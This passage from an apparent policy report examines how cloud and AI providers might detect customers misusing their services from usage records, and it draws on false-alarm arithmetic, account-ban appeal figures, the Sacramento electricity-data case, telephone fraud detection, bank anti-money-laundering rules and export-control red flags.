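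Chen and colleagues tested this vote on machines with deliberate faults. When any one detector could flag a window alone, the system flagged 81 percent of the windows that matched the expected fault's pattern, but only 6 percent of the flagged windows matched it. When two detectors had to agree, the system flagged only 51 percent of the matching windows, but 40 percent of the flagged windows matched.

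The library matters because each detector flags roughly the most unusual 1 percent of windows, whether or not anything is wrong. With a new window every second, that is about 860 flags a day from each detector on each machine. A provider looking for changes of purpose would have a comparable library only for a few distinctive uses, such as cryptocurrency mining.

Unveil is also designed to adapt to new work. When a job changes phase, the new windows join the reference and soon count as normal. In one test, only 1 percent of the flagged windows coincided with a phase change. This is useful for detecting faults, but a provider watching for a change of purpose would want to know about the new phase. Chen and colleagues also warn that Unveil may miss a fault that was present from the start and stayed stable.

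Kadel and colleagues' system also treats a change in work as a harmless cause of unusual readings. It compares each job with others of a similar type, and each machine with others running the same job. In 79 days of records containing 29 real failures and 140 artificial faults, 91 percent of its alerts were correct and it found 82 percent of the faults. Those figures measure how well it finds broken or overheating equipment, not how well it would detect a change in a customer's work.

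A provider could still borrow part of the method. The system sorts jobs into groups by features such as power use, temperature and computing efficiency, so that it can compare similar jobs. A provider could record what share of a customer's computing falls into each group every week, and test those shares as it would test the mix of services on a bill. This would give a company that rents out bare machines some idea of a customer's mix of work. But Kadel and colleagues got each job's start and stop times from the cluster's scheduling software, while a cloud provider often sees only a rented machine that runs continuously.

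## How often would an alert be wrong, and what should follow one?

How much an alert is worth depends heavily on the base rate, the share of customers who have in fact turned to harmful use. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, and 20 of them turn to harmful use in a year. Its monitor catches 90 percent of those, or 18. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,980 customers over the year, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are right is then

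18 ÷ (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percent.

Nearly all of these cases would involve legitimate customers, even though the monitor flags only 1 percent of legitimate customers. The share of alerts that are correct rises quickly as that percentage falls.

| Legitimate customers flagged in a year | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8 percent |
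| 0.1 percent | 18 | About 100 | 15 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 18 | About 10 | 64 percent |

Catching more of the harmful customers would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. If the monitor caught all 20 but still flagged 1 percent of the others, that share would rise only to 2.0 percent. With 200 harmful customers instead of 20, it would be about 15 percent. But a provider rarely knows its base rate, and the figure of 20 is only an assumption.

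Even a rate of 1 percent a year may be hard to reach. The cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 5 would produce 107 false alerts a day, or about 39,000 a year, so fewer than one alert in 2,000 would be right.

A second test can greatly reduce false alerts if it errs in different cases from the first. If it confirmed only 1 percent of the 1,000 false alerts, about 10 would remain. But a product launch raises computing, storage and API requests together, so a second test that used any of these would often repeat the first test's mistake.

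### How much legitimate usage varies

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much usage varies. It covers 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to 9,174 models hosted by one company between April 2025 and April 2026. The average was about 19,000 requests per user, but most users sent relatively few, and a small number sent very many to a wide range of models. A provider would have trouble finding similar customers to compare with these heavy users.

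Requests to most models came in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. If a customer's daily usage clusters in the same way, runs of busy days will set off more false alerts than SAS's table predicts.

Some patterns that might look suspicious were ordinary on this platform. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. One heavy user spent most of a month on a few models but briefly tried many others. Many users of one popular model became active at around the same time, which is harder to interpret. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these may have been related accounts, perhaps splitting requests to stay under the platform's limits.

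Usage also changed across the whole platform. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. DeepSeek's models dominated the early months, then lost ground to newer ones such as Qwen3-32B. A monitor that compared each customer's usage with that of a year earlier could have flagged many customers for both changes. The records do not identify which requests were legitimate, so some of the variation may come from misuse.

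Usage can also swing widely from minute to minute. *JS²* (2026) compares two sets of records that researchers use to test AI systems. Requests averaged 152 a minute and peaked at 632 in the set from Microsoft's Azure, and averaged 359 and peaked at 488 in the other, Qwen-Bailian. An alert set at three times the average would go off at the Azure peak but never on the Qwen-Bailian records. Combining many customers usually smooths out fluctuations, so a single customer's usage is probably more erratic than either set.

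A provider therefore can't safely copy a threshold from one service to another. *BurstGPT* (Wang, 2024) examined 10.31 million records from Azure's OpenAI services over 213 days and found that bursts differed between services and types of model. *BurstGPT* and *ServeGen* (2025), which draws on billions of requests to a large cloud provider, both warn that tests with unrealistic traffic misrepresent how AI systems perform. Testing a monitor only on smooth, simulated usage would probably be misleading too.

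Many ordinary business events would cause a sudden change. Most of them leave some evidence that a customer can show.

| Event | Likely change in the records | Evidence the customer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | More requests at all hours, often from new regions | A public announcement |
| Migration from another provider | A large upload, then steady use | The old provider's final bills |
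| Acquisition | New staff, cards and kinds of work on one account | Company filings |
| New model release | A sudden switch of model | The release date, which the provider knows |
| Reprocessing an archive | Heavy computing for a few weeks | A project plan or client contract |
| Adoption of AI agents | Longer prompts and rapid, repeated requests | The name of the new software |
| Software fault | Repeated identical requests or backups | An error log |

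### What account bans reveal about errors

AI companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong. The closest public figures are for bans and appeals. *Platform Security* (2025) gives Anthropic's figures for late 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its 2026 edition cover later periods.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
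|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 percent |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 percent |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4 percent of the number it imposed. The other 99.6 percent were not necessarily correct, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Some people with a good case may not have known how to appeal, or may have opened an account elsewhere. But someone who had created thousands of fake accounts would also have little reason to appeal each ban.

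The success rate of appeals is no better as an estimate. If 10.6 percent of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes, 29 times the number Anthropic reversed. But people who believe a ban was a mistake are probably more likely to appeal, so their cases may not be typical. Staff can also decide appeals wrongly in either direction, and an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period.

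The totals also combine bans made for very different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and account creation from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. A ban for the last reason can be correct even if the person did nothing harmful. The success rate tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while bans rose almost eightfold. Without a breakdown by reason, nobody outside the company can tell whether its detection became less accurate.

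Calculating the false-alert rate for usage telemetry would require the number of legitimate customers and the number of alerts that staff dismissed without a ban, as well as a complete count of wrongful bans. Anthropic also uses classifiers that read content, so its figures do not show how well usage records would perform on their own.

### Sacramento's lists of heavy electricity users

For about a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public electricity company in California with 650,000 customers, told police about customers whose electricity use looked suspicious. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a police captain worked out a system with the utility in about 2014 to find homes where people were illegally growing cannabis. In the latest version, police asked the utility about every three months for heavy users in a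 series of zip codes.

The utility looked for households that used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a month and whose usage followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. Indoor growers commonly give young plants 18 hours of light a day and mature ones 12. The test therefore combined volume with crude workload classification.

Many households use that much power for other reasons. The threshold was 7,000 kWh in 2014, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers represented residents in a lawsuit over the lists. The city says police lowered it because growers had adopted more efficient equipment. A lower threshold also covers more ordinary homes, and one of the utility's analysts admitted to using 3,500 kWh the previous month.

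The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips over ten years. That is about 3,300 a year, or one a year for every 200 customers, although some homes may have appeared repeatedly. One of the homes belonged to Alfonso Nguyen. *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. Nguyen uses an electric wheelchair and has to heat or cool his home almost constantly because of a spinal cord injury. In 2020 a deputy told him that the utility had reported his high usage, accused him of growing cannabis and put a hand over a holstered gun when he refused a search. A few years earlier, deputies had pushed their way in without a warrant and found nothing.

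The city's main evidence that the lists worked was that nearly 97 percent of its investigations into illegal growing began with the utility's data. This shows how heavily the police relied on the lists, but not how many tips were right. If officers investigated 1,000 homes and found cannabis in 20, the figure could still be 97 percent.

City police did have a staged response, though it does not seem to have applied to the sheriff's deputies who visited Nguyen. Households that used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh generally received a letter saying that someone might have grown cannabis on the property and giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If the resident did not reply, police usually asked the utility for new figures and investigated further if the pattern persisted. For households above 8,000 kWh, police generally skipped the letter. The city said it did not generally seek search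 warrants based on electricity use alone.

This process was weak because the second check repeated the first measurement. An innocent household with a permanent reason for high usage had nothing to correct, so its next reading would look just as suspicious.

According to EFF, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled in November 2025 that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, made without evidence of a particular crime, were "not an ongoing investigation", so the utility had broken a state law protecting customers' electricity data. The court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) followed on 8 January. The court rejected the claims against the city and a claim that the searches violated California's constitution.

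The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the Sacramento Municipal Utility District to stop giving police zip-code lists when there was no ongoing investigation, and to report on its compliance within 60 days. In March, EFF's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) asked for about $2.1 million in fees. The utility's *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026) had already objected to paying the residents' other costs, arguing that they had won only in part. EFF has since listed a final ruling on fees from 22 May and a "Final Return of Writ" from 28 May, which appear to belong to this case.

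The ruling is about a California privacy law and does not govern cloud companies. They face much the same practical problem, though, because the harm to Nguyen came from treating a usage figure as grounds for an accusation. If the utility had asked him about his usage instead, the mistake would have led only to a phone call.

### A response in stages

A provider can match each step to the strength of its evidence. If *p* is the chance that the customer is harmful, a step is worth taking when

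*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost to a legitimate customer.

Rearranged, *p* has to exceed

cost ÷ (cost + harm prevented).

Suppose asking a customer about an alert takes $200 worth of everyone's time and, if the customer is harmful, prevents $100,000 of harm on average. Asking is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the alert is right, is above 0.2 percent, so a 1.8 percent chance is enough to justify a question. If a suspension costs a legitimate business $300,000 and prevents $700,000 of harm when the customer is harmful, suspending is worthwhile only when *p* is above 30 percent.

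This rule fails when the feared harm is very large. If a suspension might prevent $100 million of harm, the required chance falls to 0.3 percent, and the provider could justify suspending all 1,018 customers that its monitor flagged. But cheaper steps might prevent most of that harm, and the provider's estimates of both *p* and the harm may be badly wrong. The provider should set a minimum standard of evidence for suspension, however serious the suspected use.

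| Step | Cost if the customer is legitimate | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated second check | Almost nothing | One alert |
| Question to the customer | A little staff time and some annoyance | A real change that no known event explains |
| Updated declaration of use | Paperwork, and disclosure of some business plans | An answer that describes work outside the old declaration |
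| Limit on growth | A delayed launch or migration | No adequate answer, while usage is still rising |
| Human review | Several days of work, and perhaps a request for confidential documents | Usage that conflicts with the declaration, or different kinds of evidence that agree |
| Suspension | Lost business, and disruption for people who depend on the customer | A confirmed breach, or strong evidence of harmful purpose from outside the usage records |

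For the translation company, the automated check would cover metering faults, growth at similar companies and unfamiliar sign-ins. Where possible, it should use different evidence from the original alert. The Sacramento police did not do this when they asked for new electricity figures.

If the jump to 12,000 GPU-hours remained unexplained, the provider could ask what had changed. The wording should not presume guilt. An honest company can answer "Your usage has risen twelvefold. What are you working on?" much more easily than a request to correct a violation. The question should also come from someone whose pay does not depend on the customer's spending, given the doubts about Microsoft's local staff in the Israeli case.

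The company might reply that it is subtitling films and update its declaration. If the declaration included an expected file size, millions of small audio files would conflict with it even if total storage matched.

A limit on growth might hold the company at 13,000 GPU-hours a month until it answers. The company could continue its existing work, including any harmful work, but could not increase its usage. If the alert is false, this limit would do much less damage than a suspension. The provider should set an end date so that a forgotten case does not restrict a legitimate business for months.

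Human reviewers can consider contracts, complaints and press reports that an automatic monitor would miss, but they can also introduce prejudice. EFF found that an analyst at the Sacramento utility had called a home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". The utility says the residents later dropped their discrimination claim, and the court made no finding on it. Reviewers should record the reasons for each decision, and a second person should check any decision to suspend.

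Each step also loses some harmful customers. The table below continues the example of 1,018 alerts. The numbers after the first row are assumptions.

| Stage | Harmful customers still under suspicion | Legitimate customers still under suspicion | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8 percent |
| After the automated check | 17 | 100 | 15 percent |
| After the customer's answer and declaration | 12 | 20 | 38 percent |
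| After human review | 10 | 2 | 83 percent |

The process spares 998 legitimate customers from suspension but catches only half of the 20 harmful ones. Five of the 20 avoid suspension by giving a convincing false answer when questioned. Two of the 12 suspensions are wrong, so customers need a way to appeal and to retrieve their data. A provider can reduce the damage further by disabling only the services involved, as Microsoft did.

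### Whether a staged response is too slow

A provider that spends a month asking questions may lose the advantage of an early alert. The city of Sacramento made a similar argument for its lists, saying that if police waited for complaints, the fires and violent crime they hoped to prevent would probably have happened already. Yet the city generally gave households a month to respond if their usage was below 8,000 kWh.

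Waiting does more damage when the harm grows quickly. A customer that doubles its usage every week will be using 16 times as much after four weeks. If the provider limits growth on the first day, usage stays near its starting level while the inquiry continues. The automated check and the limit can both take effect within hours, so only the more burdensome steps have to wait for better evidence. When usage is rising that fast, a provider could reasonably impose a temporary limit while it waits for the customer's first answer.

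A month's delay may matter little in a long-running deployment. In the Israeli case, a 30-day inquiry would have taken less than 5 percent of the 22 months between the first jump in usage and the August 2025 press report.

A stolen account needs a much faster response. If a theft costs the victim $100,000 a day, three days of correspondence add $300,000 to the loss. The provider should block the suspicious access key at once and call the account's owner on a phone number it had on file before the theft. If the alert is false, the owner can restore access during the call. Blocking one key is also much less disruptive than closing the account.

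Asking a question also warns a guilty customer, which may then delete records or move its work to another provider, as the Israeli ministry allegedly began to do the day after the press report. Before asking, a provider can preserve its own usage and account records, which the customer cannot delete. The provider may still lose the chance to observe the customer further. Where lives may be at risk, it could reasonably go to human review before contacting the customer.

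Some harmful work will finish before any of these steps can take effect. A customer that needs only six hours of computing could finish before a daily monitor processes its first figure. For such misuse, the provider has to set limits in advance, such as a modest default quota that new or unverified customers must ask to raise.

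## What have fraud and money-laundering controls shown?

Telephone companies and banks looked for sudden changes in their customers' behaviour well before cloud providers existed, and researchers measured how well some of their methods worked. Telephone and card companies mostly look for thieves using someone else's account. Banks also have to notice when a customer's own business changes, which is closer to a change of purpose at the translation company.

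### Learning each telephone account's habits

In the 1990s, mobile phones broadcast two unencrypted numbers that identified the account. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could pick up the numbers, program them into another phone and make calls at the account holder's expense. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes a system that the two researchers built to detect this "cloning" while working for the telephone company NYNEX. They used four months of call records from the New York City area. The records were a form of usage telemetry, since they included details such as the time, place and length of each call but not what anyone said.

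A program first compared the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each of 879 accounts and wrote rules to tell them apart. One rule might be that night calls from the Bronx are suspicious. The program kept 99 rules that applied to many accounts. The system then used 30 fraud-free days to learn how often each customer's ordinary calls matched a rule. Suppose a customer usually spends five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes scores

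(15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5 standard deviations.

Someone who lives in the Bronx would have a much higher average, so the same 15 minutes might score zero. Finally, the system added up weighted scores from the 11 most useful monitors and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold.

Fawcett and Provost tested it on 5,000 account-days, each containing one customer's calls on one day. A fifth of the days included fraud, so a system that never raised an alarm would have been 80 percent accurate. For this reason, they also estimated what the errors would cost. They counted $5 of an analyst's time for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of fraud on a day the system missed. They tuned each method separately for accuracy and for cost.

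| Method | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | 20 percent | $20,000 |
| No alarms | 80 percent | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossibly fast journeys | 82 percent | $17,578 |
| Total usage only | 88 percent | $6,938 |
| Evening calls only, the best single monitor | 89 percent | $7,940 |
| Thirteen existing methods combined | 90 percent | $6,557 |
| Fawcett and Provost's system | 92 percent | $5,403 |
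| Their system plus the thirteen methods | 92 percent | $5,078 |

Looking only for jumps in total usage saved 88 percent as much as the full system. That is encouraging for a cloud provider with little more than billing records. But a thief's calls add to the owner's, so fraud nearly always raises total usage, whereas a change of purpose may leave it unchanged. Fawcett and Provost also warn that this method's false alarms fall on a company's best customers, and that annoying them could cost far more than $5.

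One phone-fraud check looked for overlapping calls and impossible journeys, such as a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York. Its alarms were usually right, but it missed many days of fraud because they contained no such calls. A cloud provider that checks for sign-ins from two continents within an hour would probably have the same problem.

Fraud was also far more common in the test than it would be among most companies' customers. When Fawcett and Provost varied the share of fraud-free days from 75 to 99 percent, a detector consistently cost less if they adjusted its threshold for each share than if they kept the threshold fixed. A cloud provider would struggle to make such adjustments because it rarely knows its base rate.

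Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, treated fraud detection as one case of the wider problem of noticing interesting changes in behaviour. Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, listed computer intrusions, network faults and insider trading as other cases. He argued that the value of a correct alarm depends on how soon it comes, and that several alarms about the same fraud are not equally valuable. He also recommended counting false alarms per unit of time, as in SAS's table for the cumulative-sum test.

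In the telephone test, each day of fraud cost about $18 on average. An alarm on the tenth day would come after losses of about $180, while an alarm on the first day would prevent most of them. An accuracy score that treats each day separately does not reflect this difference.

Card companies also have to weigh the cost of missed fraud against the cost of wasted investigations. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues used models that took these costs into account in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*. Results from working systems are much scarcer. Bolton and Hand explain that companies withhold data and methods because publishing them would help criminals avoid detection. They also advise keeping old detection tools alongside new ones, since many new criminals don't know how earlier ones were caught.

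### Why complaints made good labels

A fraud detector needs past examples correctly labelled as fraud or legitimate use. Telephone companies got these labels from victims. Customers whose numbers had been cloned complained when they were billed for a stranger's calls. The company worked out with the customer when the fraud had happened and refunded the calls. Fawcett and Provost labelled a call as fraudulent if it appeared in the database of refunds.

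The labels still needed cleaning because staff refunded whole blocks of dates and usually accepted the customer's version in disagreements over how long the fraud had lasted. Fawcett and Provost discarded refunded calls to numbers that the customer also called at other times. They also waited two weeks before collecting the data so that more complaints could come in.

Their program also identified a few odd values, such as a cell-site code of zero, as excellent signs of fraud. These values appeared because the refund process had sometimes erased or replaced the originals. If Fawcett and Provost had not checked, their detector would have learned to recognise refunds instead of fraud. A cloud provider could make the same mistake by training on records that its staff had already changed, for example by lowering the quotas of suspected abusers.

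A telephone customer sees the bill, knows which calls are genuine and has a reason to complain. The translation company is in the same position if a thief uses its cloud account. But if the company itself starts transcribing intercepted calls, it will pay the larger bill without complaint, and the people whose calls it transcribes will probably never learn which provider stored the calls.

A provider would then have only the cases that journalists, staff or investigators happened to uncover. A detector trained on those cases would be best at finding the kinds of misuse that people already notice. Its training data would also label every undiscovered abuser as a legitimate customer.

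### From expected activity to a suspicious activity report

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, adopted customer due diligence rules in 2016. The rules require banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship to build a risk profile. Banks must also monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and update customer information when the level of risk justifies it.

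Suppose the translation company opens a bank account. It says it will receive about $60,000 a month from publishers and film companies, all by bank transfer, and spend most of that on wages. The bank records this as expected activity. Two years later, the company deposits $38,000 in cash within a week. It also receives $400,000 from two foreign trading companies and sends nearly all of it to a third firm the next day.

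The bank's software raises an alert because cash and rapid transfers do not fit the profile. An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new contract or the sale of part of the business. If the analyst finds none, an investigator examines the payments, looks up the three firms and may ask the company for invoices. If the invoices show that the company managed a large translation project and paid a subcontractor, the bank can close the case and update the profile.

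If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report, even without proof of a crime. The duty generally applies to transactions of at least $5,000 that the bank suspects involve illegal funds or evade reporting rules. It also covers transactions that are unusual for the customer if the bank looks into them and finds no reasonable explanation.

The bank generally has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes into a FinCEN database that investigators can search. The bank must not tell the company about the report, and filing it does not by itself require the bank to close the account.

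This procedure leaves the question of purpose to people who can get other evidence, such as tax records or the other firms' accounts. But it is a slow way to prevent harm. The $400,000 left the account in a day, so a report filed a month later could help investigators trace the money but not stop the transfer.

The size of the cash deposits might also be suspicious. US banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting a larger sum to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even if the money is legal. Four deposits of $9,500 on different days could be evidence that the company was trying to avoid the threshold, or they could be an ordinary week's takings from a shop it had opened.

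Enforcement of this law has punished people whose money was legitimate. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the IRS had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Staying under a threshold may show that a customer wanted to avoid a report, but not that the customer was laundering money.

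### The rules in 2026

The duty to monitor customers against their profiles remained in 2026, despite several proposed changes to related rules. In February, FinCEN told banks they no longer had to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* notes that banks still had to monitor transactions and update customer information according to risk.

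In April, FinCEN proposed a broader reform that would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. It would also move ongoing due diligence into the rules on internal controls. According to FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), the move is not meant to change the substance of that duty. The full text, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), withdrew a 2024 proposal that commenters had criticised as too prescriptive.

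Comments on FinCEN's proposed rule closed on 9 June, and the accounting firm BDO later reported that FinCEN had set no date for a final rule. The Federal Reserve issued its own version in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes both as directing banks' resources towards higher-risk customers.

On 17 November, FinCEN proposed changes to the due diligence rule itself. The changes would make February's relief permanent and specify what banks must collect about owners, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status when other risks justify it. The law firm says the changes are limited to identifying and verifying owners.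 Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

### How useful the reports are

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. That total is a poor measure of how many reports were useful, and the best-known figures on usefulness come from banks.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published a survey of 19 of them in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, the result would be about

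640,000 × 0.04 ≈ 26,000 inquiries,

or one for every 625 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion on it. Dividing the spending by the number of alerts gives $150 each, although the money also paid for other duties, such as checking customers' identities.

The institute wanted lighter rules, and its measure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database and use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. For a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But this doesn't show what share of reports helped, because thousands of investigators could be using the same small fraction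 of them.

GAO also examined costs at 11 banks, which spent about 0.4 to 2.4 percent of their 2018 operating expenses on complying with these laws. Smaller banks tended to spend a larger share. A small cloud provider might face a similar disadvantage, since it would need some of the same software and staff as a large one.

Vendors and consultants often claim that 90 to 95 percent of banks' alerts are false. In the 2017 survey, about 96 percent of alerts did not produce a report of their own, but this is not the share that were false. Several alerts can lead to one report, analysts may close an alert about a real money launderer who has a convincing story, and some reports concern legitimate customers. To measure the true rate, someone would have to establish what was happening in a random sample of accounts, including those that never set off an alert.

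### When too many reports hide the useful ones

A bank that fails to report money laundering can face a large fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens when the fines become too high. In the model, banks report transactions they consider less and less suspicious, until the reports give investigators little indication of which transactions the bank found worrying.

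Suppose a bank notices 1,000 odd transactions, of which ten are money laundering. Investigators have time to examine 50. If the bank reports only the 100 that worry it most, and these include eight of the ten, investigators who choose at random will find about

50 × 8 ÷ 100 = 4 cases.

If the bank reports all 1,000, they will find

50 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 cases.

The second approach protects the bank from any fine for a missed case, but investigators find an eighth as many launderers. Better search tools would reduce this loss by helping investigators pick out the serious reports. Even then, the bank may know things about its customers that it would leave out of a thousand hurried reports.

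Takáts found that US experience was consistent with the model. As fines increased, banks filed many more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutors' priorities also changed in those years, so the figures do not prove that excessive reporting caused the fall. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage them from filing the weakest ones.

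FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would move somewhat in this direction. FinCEN generally would not penalise a bank that had set up a proper programme unless the bank significantly or systemically failed to carry it out. It would also consider whether the bank had supplied "highly useful information" to law enforcement or national security officials. The proposal could make banks less afraid of missing a single case, but it would not charge them for needless reports.

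A government that fined cloud providers for every missed abuser could create the same problem. Providers would probably report any unexplained growth or, worse, suspend the customer. A suspension harms a legitimate customer much more than an unread report does, so the harm from providers' caution would fall largely on customers.

### Machine learning in banks

Banks have tried to reduce wasted investigations by using machine learning to rank or replace alerts. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its product had helped the bank HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity while cutting alerts by more than 60 percent. If confirmed cases doubled and alerts fell by exactly 60 percent, the share of alerts leading to a confirmed case would rise by a factor of

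2 ÷ 0.4 = 5.

That would be a large improvement, but the figures came from the vendor and its customer. "Confirmed" also meant that the bank considered the activity suspicious, a lower standard than a conviction.

*Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a more detailed test on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The researchers' model ranked transactions for investigation and outperformed the bank's existing approach. They trained it on reported cases, alerts that investigators had dismissed, and ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated. Leaving out either of the last two groups could make the results worse. A cloud provider should therefore keep records of false alarms as well as alerts that led to a suspension.

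The labels in the Norwegian test showed whether the bank had reported a transaction, not whether anyone had laundered money. A model trained on them learns to flag what investigators tend to find suspicious, and may miss any laundering method they regularly overlook. Better software can't make up for rules that encourage excessive reporting. FinCEN's April proposal would count a bank's use of effective tools such as AI in its favour, which may encourage more banks to test them.

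### What a cloud provider could adopt

A provider could easily adopt the bank's practice of recording expected activity, since a customer's declared use can serve as that record. It could also compare a customer with similar ones, as a bank can. A bank with many translation companies as customers would know that they rarely deposit $38,000 in cash, and a provider could learn how many translation companies buy speech-to-text.

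The duty to deal with an alert may be the most useful control for providers to copy. A bank's staff must find a reasonable explanation for the alert or consider reporting it. They cannot simply leave it with the account manager, who hopes to sell the customer more services. Microsoft's reforms after the Israeli case included no such rule for jumps in usage, but a provider could adopt one without any new law.

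Bank records and usage telemetry are less comparable. A bank transfer has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, which mean much the same thing at every bank, whereas a thousand GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of work on different chips. More importantly, a recipient's name can be direct evidence of purpose, as when money goes to a company under sanctions. Usage telemetry can show that the translation company transcribed a million hours of speech, but not who received the transcripts.

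US law also protects banks from civil liability when they report suspicious activity. A cloud provider that reports a puzzling increase in GPU use has no comparable general protection, and the report may violate its contracts or privacy laws. The Sacramento utility's lists, for example, broke a California privacy law.

A 2001 law also lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing if they register with FinCEN and follow its conditions. If the translation company has accounts at two banks, the banks can compare what they know, and investigators can find both banks' reports in the same database. AI companies have begun to exchange some technical indicators, as Anthropic did after the distillation campaigns, but they have no shared database of customers whose usage no longer fits their declared purpose.

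## What have export controls and checks on drug orders shown?

Exporters of sensitive goods and wholesalers of controlled drugs must also watch for customers with a hidden purpose. They work mostly from orders, which resemble usage telemetry more closely than bank transfers do. An order shows how much of a product a customer wants, but not what the customer will do with it.

### One product, two purposes

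A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a strong pulse of electricity at a precise moment. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also help set off a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, a trader in South Africa, ordered 200 of them from an American manufacturer, supposedly for a hospital in Soweto. A hospital normally needs only a handful. Acting on an anonymous tip, US agents had the manufacturer disable the first batch and then tracked it to Pakistan.

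The size of Karni's order was strong evidence because hospitals' needs are well known. An order for five would have looked normal, whatever he planned to do with them. Although the order was unusually large, the investigation began with a tip, much as Microsoft's second review began with a press report.

Governments regulate such products partly through end-use controls, which allow a sale for one purpose but forbid it or require a licence for another. The seller rarely sees the final use, so the law depends heavily on what the seller knows. Under US rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* predicts that this will matter in future cases.

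The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, explains how sellers should act on warning signs, or "red flags", in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter has to ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, then decide whether the answer explains the red flag. If it doesn't, the exporter should drop the sale or send the facts to BIS and wait. The exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, whereas a bank may report a suspicious payment weeks after the money has gone.

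Several red flags concern a mismatch between the order and the customer. The cloud examples below are hypothetical.

| Mismatch | BIS's example | Possible equivalent at a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Product and business | A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers | The translation company rents hundreds of linked GPUs |
| Quantity and need | A country with two pieces of military equipment orders parts for a hundred | A customer that declared 1,000 hours of speech a month stores a million |
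| Technology and customer | A factory that makes older chips orders equipment for advanced ones | A customer that declared simple document searches rents the newest training chips |
| Service and customer | A buyer declines routine installation and training | A new customer spending millions refuses technical support |

In another BIS checklist, *Red Flag Indicators*, the bakery orders sophisticated computers instead of lasers. It would still be odd for a bakery to have such computers delivered, but it can now rent them for an hour to forecast its sales. Small cloud customers can have a good reason to use powerful machines, so this kind of mismatch is harder to recognise.

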